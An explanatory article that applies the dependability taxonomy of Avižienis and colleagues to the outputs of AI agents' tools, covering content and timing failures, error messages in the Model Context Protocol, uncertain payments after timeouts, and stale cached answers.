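# Classifying failures of tool and API outputs by domain, detectability and consistency

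## Tools as services, and what counts as a failure

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling other programs, which are its tools. A tool may search the web, query a database, run code or fetch the weather through an API (application programming interface, the set of requests that one program accepts from others). Tools can fail in different ways, such as returning a wrong number or never responding. A classification sorts these failures by a few separate questions, so that people who build or study agents can tell which are alike and which need different treatment. The standard classification comes from dependability engineering, the branch of computing that deals with systems people have to rely on, and predates AI agents by decades.

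### What happens in a tool call

A language model produces text and cannot run anything itself. Anthropic's guide *How tool use works* describes the steps of a tool call. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a schema that formally specifies the arguments it accepts. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. Software around the model runs the tool and adds the output to the conversation, and the model continues from there. The model receives only the schema and the result, not the tool's code.

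Many tools now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. In an example from the standard's *Tools* section (2026), a request names the tool get_weather and gives the location New York. The result is a short text, 72°F and partly cloudy, with a field named isError set to false. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) notes that existing implementations write such outputs into the model's context window, the limited text on which the model bases its next step. The output appears there beside the user's instructions and the model's own reasoning, and an incorrect temperature would look no different from a correct one.

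A call can also end in an error message, and MCP has two kinds. If the request is defective, for example because it names a tool that doesn't exist, the server returns a protocol error. The standard lets the client (the program that connects the model to the server) pass this error to the model, but Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a page for server developers, treats it as a message the model never receives. If the tool fails while running, it returns an ordinary result with isError set to true and a text explanation, which the client should pass to the model. The protocol's maintainers put invalid arguments in this second category in an accepted proposal, Model Context Protocol's *input validation errors as tool execution errors*, so that the model could read the error and try again.

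Real servers report failures inconsistently. In *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, Mehan (2026) sent harmless bad requests to ten servers, producing 21 failed calls. Eight came back as protocol errors and ten as results with the error flag set. The other three looked like successes to a program because only their text showed the failure.

The tool-call boundary is the point at which a request leaves the agent and a result or error message comes back. It needs to be defined carefully because an agent contains a lot of software besides the model. Patodiya (2026), in *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks*, sent 18 prepared tool results through four agent frameworks, which are ready-made packages for building agents, and compared what came out on the model's side. OpenAI's framework kept the marker of a failed call in the data for the application but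 left it out of the request to the model. In another case, the structured part of a result contained the decision "deny" and the text part contained "allow". OpenAI's framework forwards the text by default, so a program reading that text received "allow".

These cases were constructed, so they give no failure rate for deployed agents. They do show that the classification of a failure depends on where the boundary between service and user is drawn. If the user is an agent made up of the model and its framework, a tool whose error marker is lost inside the framework did report its failure, and the agent's own software lost the report. If the user is the model alone, the framework is part of the service, and the same event is an unreported failure. From here on, the boundary is around the whole agent.

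### From fault to failure

The definitions of service and failure come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr. The paper concluded more than twenty years of committee work, which began in 1980 when the fault-tolerance committee of the IEEE Computer Society and a working group of the International Federation for Information Processing formed a joint committee on "Fundamental Concepts and Terminology". Seven position papers followed at a symposium in 1982. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* lists the later milestones: his 1985 synthesis, a 1992 book with the terms in five languages, and the 2004 paper. The book added security and malicious faults, and the 2004 paper set out how security and dependability are related.

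In this vocabulary, a system is anything that interacts with other systems, from a logic gate to a network of computers with its human operators. The service a system delivers is its behavior as its users perceive it, and a user is any other system that receives the service, human or not. A tool can therefore be the provider and an agent its user, and the service interface, where the service is delivered, is the tool-call boundary. A system's function is what it is intended to do, and its functional specification describes that function. For a tool, the specification is its name, schemas, description and any other documentation.

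Service is correct when it implements the function. A failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. That wording is deliberately tentative, because one can always ask why the programmer made the mistake, and then why nobody caught it. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell remark in an earlier report, *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, that the concept of a fault "serves to stop recursion", and that a repair shop and a semiconductor physicist will stop tracing causes at different points.

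An error in this sense is a wrong internal state, not an error message. A tool can return an error message without having failed. In one example from the MCP standard, a tool rejects a departure date because it is in the past, which is correct service in response to a mistaken request.

An invented case illustrates the chain. The MCP standard includes a second weather tool, whose output schema requires a temperature in Celsius, the conditions and the humidity. Suppose this tool gets its data from an outside service that reports American cities in Fahrenheit, and the developer forgot the conversion. The missing conversion is the fault. It lies dormant as long as the agent asks about Paris or Osaka. A request for New York activates it, and a variable that should hold about 22 now holds 72, which is an error. The tool's service has not yet failed, and a plausibility check inside the tool could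 still correct the value. Without one, the service fails when the result containing 72 crosses the tool-call boundary. The result still satisfies the schema, which requires only that the temperature be a number.

Avižienis and colleagues explain that when one system fails, the failure is an external fault for every system that receives its service. The wrong temperature enters the agent's context window and becomes an error in the agent's state. If the agent then tells a traveler to expect 72°C, the agent has also failed, and its failure is an external fault for the traveler.

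An error does not always become a failure. Redundancy can prevent one, even if it is there by accident. For example, a model has usually learned enough about weather in training to recognize 72°C as absurd. An error also causes no failure if nothing uses the erroneous part of the state, as may happen if the traveler asked only about rain.

Avižienis and colleagues add that an external fault does harm only if the system has a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets the external one in. In an agent, the obvious candidate for such a vulnerability is the lack of any check on what tools return. They define trust as accepted dependence, and measure one system's trust in another by how far it lacks ways to tolerate the other's failures. That trust may be "unthinking or unwilling". By this measure, an agent that copies tool results straight into its answers trusts its tools completely, even if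 its developers doubt the tools' reliability.

Actual incidents are harder to interpret than the Fahrenheit case, because people usually see the final effects first. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) includes an incident in which several sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used the same server and "started looking at a different repository". The fault was in session handling, and the error was session data mixed across workspaces. In such a case, the user notices the agent working on the wrong project, several steps after the fault.

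### Obeying the documentation and failing anyway

A service can fail because the system departs from its specification or because the specification describes the function badly. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against the function because service that complies with the specification can still be unacceptable to its users. The fault is then in the specification, which omits something or includes something wrong.

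The get_weather tool's schema describes the location as "City name or zip code". Suppose an agent working for somebody in Oregon sends "Portland" and gets back the weather in Portland, Maine. The tool has followed its documentation. But if its function is to report the weather in the place the user means, it has also failed, and its specification has an omission fault because it omits how the tool chooses between two cities with the same name.

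The tool's owner might well object that the request was ambiguous and that the agent should have sent a zip code. On that view, the tool worked and the agent made the mistake. The 2004 paper acknowledges that failures can be "subjective and disputable", that identifying one may take judgment, and that people sometimes recognize a failure only by its consequences.

The owner and the user disagree about whose intention determines the function. The definition ("what the system is intended to do") does not specify whose. A buyer and a supplier can settle this in a contract, but the developer of a public MCP server and the developer of an agent that calls it may never have communicated, and the model chooses the tool based only on its description.

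Those descriptions are often poor. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers and had a language model compare each description with the code. They asked the model once whether the two agreed and once whether they disagreed, and added a round of arbitration when its answers conflicted. On a test set of real tools, 96% of the mismatches this method reported were genuine. In the full collection, it found mismatches in 1,907 tools (9.93%). About a quarter of these tools had undeclared side effects, and the rest had descriptions that misstated what the tool does. Another 2,170 tools (11.3%) had no description.

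One tool in the collection was described as providing local weather forecasts, but its code fetched exchange rates. Even if the code does what its author wanted and only the description is wrong, an exchange rate is still a failure for an agent that asked about the weather.

Vague documentation raises a different difficulty. Another tool's entire description is "Process some data," and its code inserts a number and a name into a fixed sentence. Hardly any output could contradict that description, so it can't be used to show that an output is right or wrong. Anyone who calls an output from this tool a failure has to assume an intended function, based on the task at hand or what a reasonable caller would expect. It is sensible to record that assumption next to the verdict, because two people who assume different functions will classify the same output differently even if both apply the definitions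 correctly.

This is common. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) examined 10,831 MCP servers and found 3,093 that do not describe their return values and 3,449 that give parameters a wrong meaning. A program that checks outputs against documentation inherits these gaps, and it would accept Portland, Maine. Still, most verdicts are not a matter of taste. An output of 72°C for New York is wrong on any reading of the weather tool's function.

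### Four viewpoints on a failure

The 2004 taxonomy describes a service failure from four viewpoints. The failure domain is whether the content of the delivered information, its timing, or both were wrong. Detectability is whether the service signaled the failure to its users. Consistency, which applies only when a system has two or more users, is whether they all perceived the same incorrect service. Consequences are the harm that the failure does in the system's environment. The earlier report by Avižienis and colleagues uses the term "value" failures for content failures and "controllability" for detectability.

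Domain, detectability and consistency describe the form of a failure. One determines them by comparing what crossed the tool-call boundary, when, and to whom, with what should have crossed it. Severity depends on the consequences, so judging it requires looking past the boundary at what the agent and the people behind it did with the result. Severity ranges from minor to catastrophic. In a minor failure, the harm is about as large as the benefit of correct service. In a catastrophic failure, the harm is orders of magnitude larger, or beyond comparison. The number of levels in between depends on the application, as do the criteria, which may be the length of an outage, the danger to human life, the kind of information disclosed or the extent of data corruption. Engineers generally set a maximum acceptable probability for each level.

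The same kind of failure can therefore fall at very different points on this scale. Shi and colleagues found a tool for placing orders on an exchange that was described as requiring user approval before every order, but its code submitted orders immediately. An unapproved order for ten dollars is a nuisance, while one for everything in the account may be a catastrophe, even though the tool behaves the same way in both cases. To grade a failure, a developer needs to know both how the tool fails and what the agent has permission to do with it.

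## Wrong content and wrong timing

The failure domain separates wrong content from wrong timing. If a tool has returned nothing so far, waiting may be all the agent needs to do, but waiting won't correct a wrong price that the tool has already returned.

Avižienis and colleagues define a content failure as one in which the information delivered at the service interface deviates from what the function requires. For example, a shop's tool might promptly report that a kettle costs $19 when it costs $91. Content doesn't have to be numerical, so a chart with the wrong colors counts too.

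In a timing failure, the information arrives at the wrong time or lasts for the wrong length of time. An accurate freight quote is late if it reaches the agent after bidding has closed. Early failures are less common with tools, because an agent usually wants its answer as soon as possible, but they can occur when a tool is supposed to wait. For example, a tool that should return when a software build has finished may return too soon, and the agent then tries to test a program that doesn't exist yet. A download link has the wrong duration if it should work for an hour but expires after a minute.

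Content and timing can also fail together. In a halt, the service stops changing, so its users can no longer perceive any activity. For example, a progress message might read "searching, 40% complete" for hours. Silence is a halt in which nothing arrives, as when a connection stays open but carries no data. In an erratic failure, also called babbling, the service continues but its output is disordered, as when the fragments of a streamed answer arrive in bursts, garbled and out of order.

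Some of these failures are easier to tolerate than others. Avižienis and colleagues use the term "fail-controlled" for a system whose designers have restricted it to particular kinds of failure, such as silence instead of babbling. Preferring silence makes sense for an agent's tools. Both failures delay the agent, but babbling also fills the context window with text that the model may mistake for data.

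### A value and a time

David Powell of the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS expressed the distinction mathematically in the 1990s. He modeled a service as a sequence of items, each a pair of a value and a time. *The AADL Error Library* (Procter and Feiler, 2018) describes a catalog of error types that builds on this model. AADL, the Architecture Analysis and Design Language, is a standard language for describing systems such as aircraft electronics so that software can analyze their design. In the catalog's notation, an item sᵢ has an actual value vᵢ and an actual delivery time δᵢ, Vᵢ is the set of correct values, and Dᵢ is the correct range of delivery times. The item has a value error if vᵢ is not in Vᵢ, and it is late if δᵢ falls after Dᵢ.

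Aysan, Punnekkat and Dobrin, in *Error Modeling in Dependable Component-based Systems*, spell out the time range. They write T for the ideal delivery time, Δ₁ for how much earlier the item may come and Δ₂ for how much later. An item with value v and time t is correct if

v ∈ V and T − Δ₁ ≤ t ≤ T + Δ₂.

The set V can contain one exact value, a few separate values or a whole range. An account number has to match exactly, a city may have two or three acceptable names, and a temperature can be off by a degree. (Both papers write of "errors" where the 2004 taxonomy has "failures", because they look at a component from inside a larger system, which has not yet failed itself.)

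Suppose an agent needs a share's closing price for a report. It calls a tool ten seconds before the exchange closes, and the tool should wait for the close before answering. The closing price is $50.00, and an error of up to five cents either way is acceptable, so V runs from $49.95 to $50.05. The ideal answer comes T = 12 seconds after the request. An answer more than 2 seconds earlier would come while the exchange is still trading, and the agent stops waiting at 30 seconds, so Δ₁ = 2 and Δ₂ = 18, and the answer has to arrive between 10 and 30 seconds after the request.

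| What arrives | Value in V? | Time in range? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50.02 at 14 s | yes | yes | correct service |
| $52.00 at 14 s | no | yes | content failure |
| $50.02 at 6 s | yes | no | early timing failure |
| $50.02 at 41 s | yes | no | late timing failure |
| $52.00 at 41 s | no | no | content and timing failure |
| "Waiting for close", unchanged forever | no | no | halt |
| Nothing, ever | no value | no (t = ∞) | silence |
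| Scrambled digits in bursts from 3 s to 50 s | no | no | erratic failure |

The answer at 6 seconds is within tolerance only because the price hardly moved before the close. If the price had fallen by a dollar in the last four seconds, the same early answer would have been wrong in content as well as timing.

The wrong price at 41 seconds shows a small gap in the 2004 taxonomy, which divides failures of both content and timing into halts and erratic failures. A single price that is wrong and late is not a halt, so it has to be classed as erratic, even though it is not erratic in the ordinary sense. Aysan and colleagues record it as a value error and a late timing error.

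Silence is harder to classify, because an item that never arrives has no value to compare with V. Avižienis and colleagues count it as a failure of both content and timing. Aysan and colleagues treat it as a pure timing error with t = ∞, and Powell's *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality* (2004) also lists omissions and stopping in the time domain. Procter and Feiler put missing items in a separate family of "service errors", which concern the number of items delivered. The disagreement matters little if one records silence as a separate category.

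Whether one finds an error can also depend on how many items one looks at. *Architecture Fault Modeling and Analysis with the Error Model Annex, Version 2* (Feiler, Hudak and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a sender that transmits a message every 25 milliseconds to a receiver that needs 26 milliseconds on average to process one. No single message is faulty, but the receiver falls another millisecond behind with each one, and after a thousand messages it is a second behind. The AADL catalog classes this as a timing error of the sequence.

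The catalog also classifies a stuck value, one that stays the same over several consecutive items, as a value error. Under the 2004 definitions, a thermometer that always returns 72 has halted because its output is constant, even if it answers every call promptly. An agent cannot detect this failure from a single call.

### Who sets the deadline

The agent set the 30-second limit in the closing-price example. An overnight job that needed the same price by morning would have accepted the answer at 41 seconds, so the same delivery can be late for one caller and on time for another. Procter and Feiler accordingly define early and late items by a "system-specific deadline", and Powell lists early and late failures only for systems with known time bounds. If a tool's specification includes no time limit, the caller's deadline is the only one that applies.

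A caller can't tell from a missed deadline what went wrong. Powell analyzes a process P that sends a message to a process Q and waits for the reply. If a message may take at most Δ in each direction and Q may take at most σ to react, P can conclude that something has failed once the wait exceeds 2Δ + σ. For example, if Δ is one second and σ is 28 seconds, the limit is 30 seconds.

P needs both bounds to detect a failure, and a guarantee that one of them holds before it can decide what has failed. If the network is guaranteed never to take more than a second each way, a wait of more than 30 seconds means that Q has failed. Powell's example of an irrefutable guarantee is a private network for each process. An agent that calls a tool over the public internet has no such guarantee, so if it gives up after 30 seconds, it can't tell whether the server is dead, the server is slow or the network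 is slow.

Once the client gives up and closes the connection, it never receives the answer that would have arrived at 41 seconds. The agent sees no answer rather than a late one, while the tool's log may show that the request completed normally. Someone who reads only the agent's log would therefore classify the call differently from someone who reads only the tool's log.

A server can avoid a timeout by cutting its work short. For example, a price-comparison tool might query 200 shops for callers that time out after 30 seconds. At 25 seconds, only 140 shops have answered, so the tool returns the cheapest offer among them, $94. One of the other 60 shops sells the same item for $88. If the tool's function is to find the lowest price, its answer is wrong even though it arrived on time. The designer has turned a timing failure into a content failure, which may well be worse for the agent because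 it would have noticed a timeout.

The designer could instead allow partial results in the specification. Avižienis and colleagues call this a degraded mode, in which a system that has partially failed still offers some of its services, or offers them more slowly. If the designer documents that the tool may stop early, and the tool reports that it covered 140 of 200 shops, the agent can decide whether that is enough.

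Designers can also go in the other direction and turn a value error into an omission. Aysan and colleagues point out that a component can do this by withholding a value it detects is wrong. When a price feeds directly into a purchase, omitting it is usually better than returning a wrong one. Stale answers fit less neatly into either domain, since their content is wrong only because time has passed.

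### Payments that may or may not have gone through

The tools discussed so far only return information. Many tools also act, for instance by sending messages, changing records or moving money, but a pair of value and time describes only what they return to the agent.

*A distributed systems reliability glossary*, written by Antithesis with the database testers at Jepsen, distinguishes definite from indefinite errors. A definite error means the operation did not happen, which is usually the case when a database transaction aborts. If the error is indefinite, the operation may or may not have happened, or it may happen later. When an agent tries to pay a $120 bill and the call times out, the error is indefinite because the request may never have reached the server, the server may have made the payment without the confirmation getting back, or the request may still be on its way and take effect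 five minutes later.

When a payment is still in progress, it is risky to check the account and pay again if nothing has arrived, because both payments may go through. For this reason, the glossary's model doesn't allow a client process to do anything further after an indefinite error. Its next operation might run at the same time as the old one, and the process would no longer be sequential. Few practical agents could follow so strict a rule, but it explains why retrying after a timeout is risky, since the first attempt may still succeed.

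On the domain axis, the confirmation failed by silence, meaning it never reached the agent. The payment itself may be correct, late or missing, and the agent doesn't know which. It helps to judge the message to the agent separately from the change in the world. If the agent pays again and its owner loses $240, the payment tool may have carried out both requests correctly. In that case, the agent failed at its own function, and the lost confirmation was the external fault that caused the failure.

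Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested a remedy. They describe a tool call by the action, the response, and the states of the world before and after. A tool is atomic in their sense if the response faithfully reflects the change from one state to the other. They study four ways in which tools fall short of this:

- In a timeout after dispatch, the server has begun or even finished the action, but the client stops waiting before the response arrives.
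- With delayed visibility, the action succeeds, but a read soon afterward still returns the old state.
- In a partial success, only some effects of a compound action take place, and the response may nevertheless report success.
- In a stale conflict, the action fails because another process has changed the relevant data since the agent last read it.

These four modes don't correspond to the categories on the domain axis. A timeout is a timing failure of the response, and a partial success reported as complete is a content failure. A conflict may not be a failure of the tool, because a tool that refuses to overwrite newer data is probably working as its owner intended.

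The remedy is a wrapper, a layer of software around each tool call. After an ambiguous response, the wrapper waits briefly and then runs a verifier, a read-only check of whether the intended effect is present. The wrapper reports success if the effect is present and sends the action again if it is absent. If the check is inconclusive, the wrapper waits and checks once more. All attempts at an action share an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a server recognize a repeated request and carry it out only once.

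Mansoor and colleagues compared agents with and without the wrapper in a simulated environment, running both on Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. One task was to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. The other was to update an invoice row, create a matching record and mark it as recorded. The researchers injected faults at three levels, with timeout probabilities of 5%, 20% and 35% and delayed-visibility probabilities of 5%, 15% and 25%. Partial successes and conflicts were rarer. Each agent did each task 25 times at each level, for a total of 300 runs, and both agents faced the same sequence of injected faults.

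| Task and fault level | Success, baseline | Success, wrapper | Runs with duplicates, baseline | Runs with duplicates, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

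Duplicates fell in all six settings. Mansoor and colleagues call every reduction significant, but their p-values are below the usual 0.05 threshold in only four settings. The p-values for the customer task at low and medium fault levels are slightly above it (0.0502 and 0.0622). The improvement in task success is significant at this threshold only for the customer task at the high fault level.

The invoice rows show that an agent can have a high success rate and still repeat actions often. At the high fault level, the baseline agent reached the right final state in 96% of runs but repeated an action in 76%. In the customer task at the same level, the wrapped agent succeeded in every run but produced duplicates in a fifth of them. That task's success formula checks the customer's status and activation time but not the number of welcome messages, which would explain why runs with duplicates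 counted as successes.

A separate comparison tested which part of the wrapper helped on the customer task at the medium level. An agent that always retried succeeded in about 58% of runs and produced duplicates in 42%. An agent that checked but never retried did best, with 80% success and 20% duplicates. The full wrapper, which checks and then retries if necessary, had 72% success and 28% duplicates. Checking accounts for the gain here, and the retries added nothing. One likely reason is that every retry is another chance for a fault.

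The baseline was weak because the researchers instructed the model to retry without checking anything and to leave out idempotency keys. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often an agent would pay twice if it decided for itself how to retry. The researchers also wrote the verifiers by hand for the two tasks, and a verifier that reads an outdated state can itself cause a duplicate. Still, the case for checking before a retry also has support outside this experiment, because engineers of distributed systems have long used idempotency keys against the same problem.

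### Where an error message belongs

Suppose the closing-price tool replies after 14 seconds that its data provider is unavailable. The reply arrives in time but doesn't contain a price. One can classify this as a content failure or as a kind of silence.

The argument for classifying the failure as content is that an item arrived and its value is not in V. Powell's list of failures supports this, since its value domain includes a "non-code" failure, which is an output outside the valid set. The recipient can therefore recognize the output as invalid, and Powell labels the failure "signaled". MCP-Injector, a fault-injection tool for MCP, also classifies error messages as content failures. The wording of the 2004 taxonomy also supports this, because a failure counts as silence only when no service at all is delivered.

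The argument for counting an error message as silence is that the agent asked for a price and did not receive one. Aysan and colleagues count it as an omission when a component withholds a value it has found to be wrong. An error message sent in place of the value would then be a separate signal that belongs to the detectability axis. This view reserves "content failure" for wrong information that an agent might use by mistake. It also groups cases by remedy, since the agent can wait, try again or ask another source after either silence or an error message of this kind.

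Read literally, the definitions favor the label "content", but "silence" is more useful for deciding what an agent should do next. Neither label fits every message. If the tool replies that no such share exists when it does, the reply is false and therefore a content failure on either view. For actions, the message's wording matters more than its label. "Card declined" is normally a definite error, but "the bank did not respond" leaves the payment as uncertain as a timeout does, even if the message arrives promptly.

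Whether error messages count as content can change failure statistics a great deal. Suppose that of 100 failed calls, 60 returned an error message, 30 timed out and 10 returned a wrong price. Content failures make up 70% of the total if error messages count, and 10% if they don't.

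## Whether a stale answer is a content failure or a timing failure

A stale answer is one that was correct earlier but is no longer correct when a tool returns it. Tools return stale answers mostly because they work from copies. A search engine uses an index of pages it downloaded earlier, and many APIs keep recent results in a cache to avoid fetching them again. If the source changes, the copy stays wrong until it is refreshed.

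### Age and missed versions

Staleness can be measured by age, the time since the value was last correct, or by the number of updates the copy has missed. Cho and Garcia-Molina use age in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, which studies how a search engine should refresh its copies of web pages. A copy's age is zero while it matches the source and grows from the moment the source changes. *Age of Information in Gossip Networks* (2023) counts missed updates as "version age", the source's current version number minus the copy's.

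Measuring staleness by age and by version can give different results. Suppose a shop changed the price of a kettle once, 30 days ago, and a tool still returns the old price. Another tool returns a share price that was correct three seconds ago but has changed 40 times since. The kettle price is far more stale by age (30 days against three seconds), but the share price is more stale by version (40 updates against one). Neither measure shows how far off the value is. If a shop raises a kettle's price from $40 to $45 and then lowers it back to $40, a copy from before both changes is two versions behind but still correct, so it isn't a stale answer.

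Both measures differ from the time since somebody made the copy. Communications engineers use a measure of this kind, called the age of information. *From Information Freshness to Semantics of Information and Goal-oriented Communications* (Luo, Delfani and colleagues, 2025) surveys it and its many variants. The age of information keeps growing even if the source never changes, so a year-old copy of a page that nobody has edited has a high age but is still correct.

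### An old answer can arrive on time

Staleness is arguably a content failure because timing, as Avižienis and colleagues define it, concerns the delivery of an answer, and a stale answer can arrive within milliseconds. It often arrives sooner than a correct one would, because reading a copy is faster than querying the source.

When a quantity changes over time, so does its set of correct values, which can be written as V(t). A stale answer has a value that belonged to this set at some earlier time but is not in V(t) when the tool delivers it. This is a content failure because the value is wrong, even though the delivery time is within the permitted range.

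Luo and colleagues make a similar distinction for networks between latency, which is the delay of each packet, and timeliness, which is how fresh the receiver's information about the source is. A network could deliver every packet in a millisecond and still leave the receiver with old information if the source seldom sends an update.

### Values that are valid for a limited time

Engineers of real-time systems, such as engine controllers, have reason to disagree, because for them whether a value is usable depends partly on time. Ramamritham's *Real-Time Databases* requires data to be temporally as well as logically consistent, because the data describe a changing environment. Each value has a validity interval, and the system has to refresh the value before the interval ends.

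Course slides from the University of Pennsylvania (2010), based on a textbook by Hermann Kopetz, include the example of a traffic light. The observation "the traffic light is green" remains accurate for at most the length of the yellow phase, since a light that was green a moment ago can't turn red any sooner. For a measured quantity, the limit is the tolerable error divided by the fastest possible rate of change. In another example from the slides, the temperature of engine oil changes by at most 10% a minute and the controller tolerates an error of 1%, so a reading is good for six seconds. By the same division, the position of an accelerator pedal, which can change by 100% in a second, is good for 10 milliseconds (the slides give 3).

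On one view, a stale answer is a timing failure because the value was used after its deadline. *Temporal Consistency of Data and Information in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) describes a controller that reads a sensor, computes a setting for a machine and applies it after too long a delay, which may be catastrophic. If the sensor measured correctly and the controller calculated correctly, the delay alone explains the harm.

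The word "duration" in the 2004 definition gives this view some support. If a station's departure board shows a platform number for ten minutes after the train has moved to another platform, the information has lasted too long. But a tool call delivers one answer at one moment, and nothing remains on display afterwards. For tool calls, then, the 2004 definitions support classifying a stale answer as a content failure.

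However, the real-time view is often right about the cause. When a source's update reaches a tool's cache late, the delivery is a timing failure. For the tool, the late delivery is an external fault that leaves an old value in its state, and when an agent calls the tool and gets that value, the tool's own failure is a content failure. Two people can therefore describe the same incident as a timing failure and a content failure and both be right, if one is looking at the link between source and cache and the other at the tool-call boundary.

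A value can also become outdated after the tool returns it correctly. If an agent reads a price at nine o'clock and uses it at noon, the tool hasn't failed, and the outdated value is an error in the agent's state. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) found that agents sometimes rely on an outdated observation from earlier in a conversation and skip a call they should have made. They also needlessly repeat calls for information that is unlikely to have changed.

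### A stock quote, a census figure and a cached page

An answer fails under the content view if it differs from the current value, and under the real-time view if its validity interval has expired. The two tests often give the same result, but not always.

| Answer | Matches what the caller asked for? | Within its validity interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Share price from 15 minutes ago; the price has moved from $50 to $52 | no | no |
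| Share price from 15 minutes ago; the price is still $50 | yes | no |
| 2011 census count, given as today's population | no | no |
| 2011 census count, given as the result of the 2011 census | yes | yes, permanently |
| Cached web page past its expiry time; the page has not changed | yes | no |
| Cached web page before its expiry time; the page has changed | no | yes |

When the share price hasn't moved, the tool has given correct service under the 2004 definitions. Its price feed may have been frozen for 15 minutes, but that fault has not yet caused a failure. An engineer would still want to know about the frozen feed, so a validity interval is a good basis for an alarm, even though you can't tell from it whether a particular answer was wrong.

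The census figure is stale only as an answer to some questions. It will never be out of date as a report of what census takers counted in 2011, but it is wrong as India's current population. Nobody could name the day it became wrong, because a population changes a little every day, so judging it stale requires a tolerance, such as 1%. Counting missed versions is also little help, because the figure is zero censuses behind until India publishes a newer one, however old it is.

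*HTTP Caching* (2022), a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines staleness for HTTP, the protocol that browsers and most APIs use for their requests. A cached response is "fresh" while its age is below its freshness lifetime and "stale" afterwards. The server that owns the page normally sets this lifetime to a period in which the page is not expected to change significantly. If the server sets none, the cache may estimate one, typically as 10% of the time since the page was last modified. A page last modified ten days ago would get a lifetime of one day.

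"Expired" would be a clearer word for what HTTP calls stale. If the owner edits the page five minutes after the cache copies it, the copy is wrong but remains fresh in HTTP's sense for the rest of the day. An expired copy may still be correct, and the IETF points out that an expiry date doesn't imply the page will change then.

### When the documentation allows a 60-second lag

Suppose a price tool is documented to return quotes that are up to 60 seconds old. An agent asks for a share price and gets $50.00, which was correct 40 seconds ago. The price is now $50.60. The answer meets the specification, but whether it is a failure depends on the task. If the agent is summarizing the day's trading, the 60-cent difference is probably harmless. If the agent should buy only below $50.25, the stale quote leads to a purchase its owner did not want.

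The tool's owner can argue that its function was to report a price no more than a minute old. On that definition, every price from the last 60 seconds is in V, the tool worked correctly for both agents, and the developer of the trading agent chose an unsuitable tool. The trader can reply that a price tool's function is to report the current price, and that a specification that allows a minute's delay describes that function badly. The owner's argument is stronger if the lag is stated in the tool's description, which the model receives, than if it is stated only on a web page for developers.

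Some commercial products document much longer lags. Microsoft's *Consistency levels* describes Azure Cosmos DB, a database that keeps copies of its data in several regions. Under a setting called "bounded staleness", a customer limits how far one region may fall behind another, measured in versions or seconds, whichever limit is reached first. For an account with several regions, the lowest limits are 100,000 writes and 300 seconds. If a region exceeds the limit, the database slows new writes until the region catches up. A tool that reads from such a region could therefore return a value almost five minutes old without violating the database's guarantee. Since regions may lag by different amounts, two callers could also get different values.

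A limit of this kind describes the worst case, and most reads may be far more current. *Probabilistically Bounded Staleness for Practical Partial Quorums* (2012) shows how to estimate the probability that a read is no more than k versions behind, and the probability that a new version has become visible to readers within a time t. Microsoft shows its customers a measure based on this work. Such a probability would be more useful to the trading agent's developer than the 60-second limit, because it would help them estimate how often the agent will act on an old price.

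### What a caller needs in order to recognize staleness

A price of $50.00 looks the same whether it is current or a week old, so the caller needs more information, such as a timestamp, to recognize a stale answer.

A timestamp is useful only if it records when the value was observed. Some developers stamp each result with the time at which the tool sent it, which makes old data look new. The caller also has to know the present time, which a language model can't work out from its training, and roughly how fast the quantity changes. Cho and Garcia-Molina supply the mathematics for the last step. If a page changes at random at an average rate λ, the probability that a copy is still correct after a time t is

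e^(−λt).

If a page changes once a day on average, a six-hour-old copy has about a 78% chance of still being correct, and a day-old copy about 37%. A share price that changes several times a second is almost certain to have changed within a few seconds.

A caller can use a version number to detect a stale answer without a clock, but needs something to compare it with. Version 20 may be the latest or three versions behind. HTTP handles this with a conditional request. The client sends the tag of the version it holds, and the server either replies that nothing has changed or sends the new content.

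HTTP also has an Age field, which gives the estimated number of seconds since the original server produced or last confirmed the response. If a response spends 40 seconds in one cache, 15 in another and one in transit, its Age is 56. The field's presence means that the original server did not produce or confirm the response for this request, but a cache may omit the field, so a response without it may also have come from a cache. The field doesn't count delays behind the original server, so if that server reads from a database copy that is five minutes behind, the response still starts with an age of zero. The tool's code receives the Age field, but the model doesn't unless the tool's developer copies it into the result.

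A model may ignore information about a result's age even when it receives it. *TRAP* (2026) replayed tool results from one task to an agent working on another, and compared results that showed their age and version with results that had those fields removed. When the result was very old, the agent acted on it in all ten trials without the fields and in six of ten with them, although one field labeled the result's age "high_stale". With only ten trials per condition, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.09 for the difference. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, agents also continued to misjudge when to repeat a call after receiving explicit time information.

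### HTTP's discontinued warning

HTTP once had a warning for expired responses. In the 2014 version of the caching standard, the IETF recommended that a cache add a Warning field with code 110, "Response is Stale", whenever it sent an expired response. Code 111 meant that the cache had tried and failed to check the response with the original server. A browser or other client that received these warnings was supposed to show its user as many of them as possible.

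Few developers implemented this, so the 2014 version relaxed some of the requirements. The 2022 version made the field obsolete because caches rarely generated it and clients rarely showed it to users. The IETF also notes that recipients can get the same information from other fields, such as Age.

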